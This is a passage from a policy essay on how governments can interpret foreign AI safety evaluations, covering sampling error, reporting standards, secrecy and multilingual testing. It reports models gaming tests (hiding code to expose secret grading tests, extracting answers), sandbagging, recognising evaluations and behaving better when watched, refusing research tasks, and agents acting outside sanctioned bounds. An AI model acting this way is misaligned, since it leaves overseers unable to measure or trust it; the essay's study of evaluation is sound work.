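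AISI is also open about the limits of its elicitation, meaning its efforts to draw out what a model can do. It caps the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model can read and write during a task. Each attempt on the network could use up to 100 million tokens, and the results were still improving at that limit. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI set a cap of 2.5 million so that it could compare models over time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, acknowledges that this cap understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. Readers therefore know that the models can do more than the scores suggest, but not how much more.

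A country can check whether a risk judgement follows from the evidence given for it with little more than a careful reading of the report. Anyone can see, for example, that Anthropic's judgement of Claude Opus 5 depends on its earlier rating of Fable 5 being right. But a reader can't tell whether a developer chose its pass mark before or after seeing the scores unless the developer published the mark in advance.

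### Why two clean reports may count as one

A ministry that can't check a report may feel safer with a second one, but the second should reassure it less if both tests could have missed the same thing.

Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the available test misses 30 percent of dangerous models but never flags a safe one. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous. The test would catch 70 of those and pass the other 30, along with all 900 safe models. Since 30 of the 930 models with a clean report would be dangerous, one clean report lowers the probability from 10 percent to 3.2 percent.

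A second team then tests the 930 models that passed. If its test also misses 30 percent of dangerous models, for reasons unconnected to the first team's, it catches 21 of the 30 dangerous models and leaves 9 among the 909 that pass both tests. But if it uses the same tasks in the same way, it misses the same 30 models and its report adds no new information.

| Reports on the model | Dangerous models among those that passed | Probability that the model is dangerous |
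|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| One clean report | 30 of 930 | 3.2% |
| Two clean reports, the second with the same method and blind spots | 30 of 930 | 3.2% |
| Two clean reports, the second catching a third of what the first missed | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| Two clean reports from independent tests | 9 of 909 | 1.0% |

These numbers are made up. Nobody knows the real miss rate of a test for dangerous abilities, because nobody knows which of the models that passed are dangerous. A ministry can still look for reasons why two tests might fail together.

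Two teams can agree on a wrong result because they used the same test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found versions of a single virology test in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, in which a model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. If a second team had repeated OpenAI's easier version, it would have reached the same wrong conclusion that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

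Two teams may also depend on the same information or the same setup, since the developer often supplies both. Common tools such as Inspect make results easier to compare, but a flaw in a tool gives everyone who uses it the same wrong answer. Under the Network's July 2026 guidance, testers should check that their results are broadly in line with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a good way to find a faulty setup, but it would do harm if testers treated the developer's score as correct and adjusted their own method until it matched.

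### What ten attempts can show

After its April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer version took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model had become twice as good at hacking in a few weeks.

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate of 30 percent, or a higher or lower one. The exact 95 percent interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 7 to 65 percent. For 6 successes in 10, it runs from about 26 to 88 percent, so the two ranges overlap a lot. If two checkpoints both had a true success rate of 50 percent, their counts over 10 attempts would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of comparisons.

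The newer checkpoint also took over "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI therefore had a fairly good case that the newer checkpoint was better, but a reader who saw only the two counts for "The Last Ones" couldn't have made it.

Small samples matter most when a model fails every time. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 percent, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time. An attacker who tried ten times with a model that has a 26 percent success rate would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need 59 attempts without a success to bring the upper limit down to 5 percent. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so it is understandable that AISI stopped at ten.

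Question-and-answer tests are cheaper to run in bulk, but they have the same problem on a smaller scale. Canada's safety institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the innovation ministry's (ISED) website. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

The model's name in a report also isn't specific enough, so anyone comparing results has to say which checkpoint they mean. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and half as often as the second. These counts are no longer the record, since GPT-6 Astra has beaten the British government's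 hardest hacking test in five hours, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026).

### How to score a model that cheats

Testers can also disagree about what counts as a success. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June 2026, METR ran them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

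METR (2026) published three results, depending on how it scored the cheating.

| What METR did with cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything this long |

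METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Its usual rule of not counting cheating as success makes sense for a company that wants to know how much useful work a model can do, since cheating on a task doesn't get the work done. A ministry worried about hackers might reasonably want to count some of the cheating, because getting at files that someone has tried to hide is part of a hacker's skill. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, the ministry would not have known that cheating could be counted differently.

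METR still had to say how risky the model was. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI gave it. To that extent, METR, like a ministry abroad, relied on results it had not produced.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and a ministry should look for a similar note in any outside evaluation.

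METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught the misbehaviour and told METR about it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### Models that recognise a test

People in psychology studies may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Such a model might underperform on purpose to hide a dangerous ability, which is known as sandbagging, or behave better than it would with real users.

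In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often o3 mentioned tests during training. By then, O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness*, frontier models could distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo later tested early versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and saw so much awareness of being tested that it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

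Chinese models showed almost no sign of recognizing safety tests until 2026, then came close to American models within a few months, as Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. More capable models have consistently been better at recognizing tests, according to TNW's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, so this will probably become more common.

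Recognising a test doesn't necessarily help a model to cheat it. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a January summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI had found that models could underperform on purpose, or sandbag, when prompted, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. By the middle of the year, Apollo had seen GPT-5.6 Sol try to work out what a sandbagging test was for and adjust its answers. Forkast reports that the model guessed completely wrong in about 70 percent of the samples, so its strategy didn't work.

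In an OpenAI study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases, but only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being tested (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

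This seems to be because many models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task. In the second case, they presumably took the warning for a trick and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample. Still, a ministry can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

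In November, a researcher writing under the pseudonym peralice gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with an easy opportunity to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent after the researcher added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

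If the result holds, it may affect how to read Anthropic's figures, which show Mythos 5.2 reaching outside its test environment far less often than Mythos 5.1. If Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, as the 5.1 versions did, some of that improvement could come from the model recognising the tests rather than from better behaviour in general, and nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how much.

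AISI now checks whether models can tell its tests from real use. It did so in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The team confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part. When a model refuses a task, testers cannot see whether it would have sabotaged it.

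A reader can check whether a report states how often a model mentioned being tested, but a low figure is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the tests. Researchers who examined the inner workings of Mythos found that it recognised tests without mentioning them in its reasoning, according to the same forum post that described Apollo's work. The most useful check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Only the developer has the records of real use, so even the best institute can't make this comparison alone, which is one of the better arguments for requiring developers to publish it.

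### What a report has to contain

*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, takes outside testers step by step through automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It says testers should write down, before starting, exactly which ability they want to measure and why the chosen test measures it. They should typically set aside 20 to 30 percent of the questions for the final score. They should also record every setting they tried and discarded.

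Testers should report the uncertainty in their results, look for cheating, and say whether the model mentioned being tested. They should keep the full logs, along with the model version, the company that hosted it and the code they used. A report that followed this guidance would let a reader judge fairly well what a test had measured and how hard the testers had tried. But the Network doesn't tell testers to publish their logs, only to keep them, so a ministry would still have to ask for them.

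The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and risk judgements depend on that interpretation. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, human uplift studies and tests of what models tend to do. It refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents, so AISI's simulated networks and METR's long coding tasks fall largely outside it. These limits are reasonable for a first document, but they exclude most of the tests that concern governments most.

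McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a more detailed reporting standard for question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard's 28 criteria, in six groups, cover why the test matters for a particular threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's ability, how the model did, how people did on the same questions, and how the developer interpreted the results. A high score means that a developer reported its test well, but the test itself may still be poor.

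The criteria on interpretation are the most useful for a government abroad. Developers should say which results would rule a danger in or out, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. They should also say how long staff had to study the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed about them.

Reed and colleagues scored the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. Seven criteria were not met by any of the reports. No report gave an example question, which readers need to judge what a test measured, or full details of elicitation, which they need to judge how hard the testers tried. The reports also didn't give conditions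 that would prove their conclusions wrong, so it's hard to say whether those conclusions follow.

Missing details can change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its report showed a model that had improved somewhat. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

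McCaslin and colleagues hadn't published STREAM when the companies wrote these reports, and the companies have had more than a year to improve since. Reed and colleagues chose companies that reported more than most, so other companies' reports from the same period were probably worse. Scoring takes some judgement, and in most cases two members of Reed's group scored each test separately before the group settled any differences. The group then sent the results to the companies for comment.

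A small ministry could use STREAM without a laboratory. One trained official could go through a system card in a few days, list what was missing and ask the supplier for it. If the supplier refused, the ministry would at least know which parts of the conclusion it was taking on trust.

### Results that have to stay secret

A supplier may have a good reason to withhold test material, since publishing it can help attackers or spoil later tests. A gap in a report is weak evidence that someone is hiding a bad result, especially in biology and hacking.

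For other governments, it matters more who may see the secret part. The *Issue Brief* on biological tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, sorts information into three tiers. The public gets the main findings and a study's limitations, trusted networks get in-depth methods and detailed interpretation, and even fewer people get specific weaknesses and private test questions. Canada's institute proposes something similar, with members of the Network among the trusted parties. Most governments are not members, so they would get the conclusions without the details needed to check them.

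Governments outside these circles could ask for three things that would reveal much less than a full report.

A trusted outsider could vouch for information that a developer withholds from the public. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to a third party, such as a safety institute, and print its statement in their report. A useful statement would confirm that the details exist and also say whether the questions suited the threat, whether the testers had tried hard enough, and whether the withheld results supported the conclusion. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release and has published its own reports on some of them, could do this as well as an institute. The ministry would still have to trust the outsider, but the outsider would have seen the evidence and would have no model to sell.

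Governments could also share test questions in confidence. Canada's institute wants testers to keep a large part of their questions private, and suggests that the Network's members could hold them. A country outside the Network could write its own questions, for instance on fraud in its own languages, and ask AISI to run them on a closed model. It would then know what the model had been asked, and could read the answers if the developer allowed it.

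The same country could check how AISI works by asking it to run the questions on an open-weight model as well, then running them on that model at home. If the results roughly agreed, the country would have good evidence that AISI runs tests as it describes, and better evidence than published reports could provide. This would not show how hard AISI tried with the closed model.

Finally, an official from the relying country could watch a test, in person or by video link. The official could choose at random which tasks to run, count the attempts, and note any that staff discarded. This is a much weaker check than running one's own tests, as European regulators did with the 737 MAX. The official would see whether the testers followed the procedure they described, but would need expertise to notice that a better prompt might have got the model further. The developer would have to agree, and the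 official would need a security clearance for some tests.

Technical tools might one day replace the witness. Charnock and colleagues describe secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where outsiders can test a model without being able to copy it. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company show mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. An enclave currently needs all the parties to be online at once, and such tools are not yet efficient enough for very large calculations. For the next few years, sending an official to London as a witness will probably be simpler.

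## Do results from abroad hold at home?

An official who watches a test in London can see that AISI followed its procedure, but the result may still not apply in Nairobi. People there may use the model in Kiswahili, and a bank there may have bought a version with different safeguards from the one AISI tested. Kenya's computer networks may also be easier or harder to break into than AISI's practice network.

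### Safeguards in other languages

The most direct evidence on language comes from the Network's three published joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Who ran the models | Who graded the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 pilot | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 14 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore; only the United States ran the language test | Software, against known answers |
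| February 2025, safeguards | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (both open-weight) | 10 | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | A judge model, then people at each institute |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight | 9 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two judge models, and people at each institute |
| July 2025, hacking | Two unnamed open models | Not compared | United Kingdom, EU AI Office and Australia | Whether the model completed the task |

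In the pilot, the three teams gave Llama the same school maths problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the American team measured 96.4 percent correct answers, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. After comparing code and logs, the teams traced the difference to the limit on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. On a reading test, the American team spent more time refining its instructions to the model and measured a score of 82.7, against 73.3 for the British team.

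These gaps arose between three institutes that were trying to use the same methods, so a difference of five or ten points between countries may have nothing to do with language. In the American team's language test, Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the team's worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

In the February 2025 exercise, the institutes tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts, in whole or in part, into nine languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or with breaching someone's privacy, and 251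 tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

On average, human graders accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result. But on prompts designed to trick the models, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points in a single category. A ministry in Nairobi would want to know which model did better, but the report does not identify the models.

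English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, the best of the other languages scored about 8 points higher than English for one model and 14 for the other. Some failures were hard to grade as safe or unsafe. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's parent, a model switched to English partway through its answer and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born.

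Automated grading was less reliable in some languages than in others. The judge model disagreed with human graders on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, and on more than 5 percent in six of the ten languages. In the most common disagreement, the judge model passed an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. An institute abroad that relied on such a judge could not notice these errors unless someone on its staff read the language.

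### Agents in other languages

The July 2025 exercise covered agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each language. To pass, an agent had to refuse harmful tasks and complete harmless ones without leaking private data or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a file. The larger, closed model passed between 33 and 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open one passed between 14 and 35 percent. Overall pass rates were slightly higher in English, but only because of the larger model.

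The pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it tried a harmless task and couldn't finish it. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Translation probably added failures, since the institutes had to translate parts of the software tools as well as the tasks, and mismatches between the two sometimes broke the tools. Each model did each task only once per language, and a difference of two points is about three tasks.

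Judge models did worse on these tasks than on chat answers. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that India has no member institute in the Network, and that Kenya graded answers in Kiswahili but used scoring tools that Singapore had built. They claim that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools, but not that this caused the errors.

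UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that automated judges were usually more lenient than people, though they were stricter in Mandarin. A country that accepted automated grades from abroad would therefore usually consider an agent safer than its own human reviewers would.

The hacking tests show how quickly a finding about test methods can go out of date. In July 2025, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, but UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. By May 2026, the lower cap was limiting GPT-5.5's performance. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the Office among the three members that ran the hacking tests, so it has some practical skill of its own as well as its contractors.

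The models the Network named were already public, and nothing in the descriptions of the unnamed ones suggests that any was unreleased. The exercises therefore show that institutes can share tasks, translations and grading for models that anyone can get, but not that they could share an unreleased model. All the models were also far behind today's frontier, so the gaps between languages may now be smaller or in different places.

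### One test in two countries

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise by the Network published after July 2025. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the closest successor, in which Singapore and South Korea tested AI agents for data leaks. Each country's institute ran the same 11 scenarios, such as handling refunds or setting up accounts for new staff, ten times on each of three unnamed models, for 660 runs in all.

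| Model | Runs with no safety failure, Singapore | Runs with no safety failure, South Korea | Fully safe and fully correct, Singapore | Fully safe and fully correct, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (larger, open-weight) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
| C (smaller, open-weight) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, so a company choosing among the three could have used either set of results. But a company that wanted an agent to be fully safe in at least half its runs would have accepted Model A based on Singapore's figures and rejected it based on South Korea's. The institutes attributed the difference to how each had set up the test and the software around the models. Each figure comes from around 110 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 39 and 8 percent.

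The final report by Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (June 2026) covers 12 tasks and five kinds of data leak. In both countries' earlier runs, the judge model and human checkers disagreed about safety in 18 percent of sampled cases. The published differences make this exercise more useful to a third country than a single agreed score would have been, because they show how much a foreign score might change when someone else runs the test.

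### The gravest risks in other languages

None of these exercises tested whether models would help with weapons in languages other than English. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and advanced hacking risks are mostly in English. Safety training in other languages is rare and covers only a handful of them.

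Weaker safeguards in other languages affect English-speaking countries too, because an attacker in London can translate a forbidden request into one of those languages or mix two languages in one prompt. English-only tests may also miss abilities. If some of the relevant technical literature is in another language, a model may give better answers when it draws on that literature.

Few people could fill the gap, because writing a biology test in Kiswahili, for example, takes both fluency in the language and expertise in the science. The Frontier Model Forum notes that export controls may also limit who can see the questions. It suggests full testing in a few languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum set of safety checks in the rest. Tests of whether attackers can get past the safeguards should cover more languages, since an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

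### The version tested and the version on sale

It's unclear whether safeguards weaken outside English because of the model itself or the filters the developer puts around it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Many published results cover only one of the two.

To measure how much damage a model could help someone do, UK AISI turns off some of the developer's filters and gives the model access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*. Zhang (2026) reports in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* that when AISI said agents had taken unsanctioned action in such a test, Anthropic replied that the set-up did not represent any model it had deployed, and OpenAI said it did not reflect ordinary use. The Next Web reports that in AISI's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, the model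 attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs.

A hospital or bank in a third country should care most about results for the product it will use, with safeguards on, because its patients and customers will encounter that version. The country's cyber security agency should pay more attention to results with safeguards off, because a determined attacker may get past them or wait a few months for an open-weight model with similar skills. AISI's published hacking results are mostly from tests with safeguards off, so they help the agency more than the hospital or bank.

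If a developer's filters work well in English but poorly in Kiswahili, the hospital's actual protection probably lies somewhere between the two results. The hospital can find out where only by testing its own product in Kiswahili.

The product may also change after the test, as Mythos did from one version to the next. Even with an open-weight model, the version in use can differ from the one an institute tested. The pilot teams listed compression, which lets a model run on cheaper computers, as one choice that can change a score. A small hospital is more likely than AISI to run a compressed version.

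Singapore has done the most to move testing closer to what people use. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that evaluators should also test the applications built on models, because people use AI through them. In Singapore's 2025 pilot with firms that use generative AI, testers mostly wrote their own tests for each product and rarely used off-the-shelf ones, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). In 2026 people from 14 countries in Asia and the Pacific tried to make applications leak data in English and in regional languages. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages.

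### What only the country knows

A government also knows things about its own exposure that no foreign tester could, such as the state of its computer systems. AISI can measure how well a model breaks into a small practice network, but it couldn't have known that an old Medicare statistics portal would let an agent in. A power company can compare its own equipment with AISI's description of the practice network, and it would be unwise to send a full account of its weaknesses abroad to get a better test.

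A country's police and banks know which tricks local criminals are using to take people's money this year, so they can help keep tests such as Kenya's ten fraud tasks up to date.

Laws and institutions also affect how serious a model's answer is. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an answer that is fairly harmless where laboratories check their customers but could be a real help to an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials. In the February 2025 exercise, Canada's institute found that a prompt meant to test copyright violations was pointless in Canada, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright there since 2016.

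The results of human uplift studies also depend on local conditions. Someone who reads English can find a lot through an ordinary web search, while someone who reads only a language with little technical material online may gain more from the same model, or less if the model is poor at that language. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants separate baselines for each language.

### Which results travel

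This suggests dividing the work. Institutes such as AISI would measure what a model can do in general, for example whether it can take over a practice network, and other countries would use the results. Each country would then test its own languages, products and systems. Home tests need far less computing, and many need no early access because they cover products already on sale.

The objection is that the two kinds of test overlap. A model's measured ability depends on the language of the questions, and whether an answer is judged dangerous depends on what local people could already do without the model. Home tests also borrow methods from abroad. Singapore's tools, for example, scored Kenya's tasks. If those tools process Kiswahili badly, the local result will be wrong because of the foreign tools.

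Alarming results from abroad are more likely to hold at home than reassuring ones. If AISI finds that a model can break into a network when instructed in English, criminals in Kenya can also instruct it in English, so the danger applies there without a further test. If AISI finds that a model refuses to help, the refusal may hold only in the languages and for the version that AISI tested. A government can reasonably act on a foreign warning straight away and treat a reassuring foreign result as a reason to run its own tests.

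Local results should also be shared abroad. If Kenyan testers find that a safeguard fails in Kiswahili, anyone in the world can use Kiswahili to get around it, so the developer and other institutes need to know.

A small institute still has to choose where to begin. According to UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and then to start with light tests. For example, a health ministry might put 200 questions from real patients to the chatbot it plans to buy and have local doctors grade the answers.

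### Measuring the disagreement

Governments can't yet say how much a foreign result should count at home, because nobody has separately measured the reasons test results disagree on the same model. A useful study would have institutes in several countries test one named version of a model on the same tasks. Each institute would run the tasks several times in English and in its own language, and people would grade a share of the answers in both languages.

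Such a study could separate three causes of variation in scores that existing exercises mostly leave mixed together. Repeated runs in one laboratory would show how much scores vary by chance. Comparing English scores from different laboratories would show the effect of set-up, and comparing scores in two languages from one laboratory would show the effect of language. If laboratories differed by 20 points in English and the language gap was 5, a ministry should examine the laboratories' methods before paying for translation. If laboratories differed by 5 points and the language gap was 20, it should test at home before relying on any score from abroad.

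The Network plans more guidance on testing agents and could publish a measure of disagreement with its next exercise. Singapore and South Korea have come closest to publishing such a measure, but their work involved only two institutes, did not compare languages and did not name the models. A first attempt could use an open-weight model, because no developer would have to agree. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant run models itself and lead part of the work. This would also improve the study, since Kenya could then repeat its own tasks and check whether the scoring tools had read the answers correctly.
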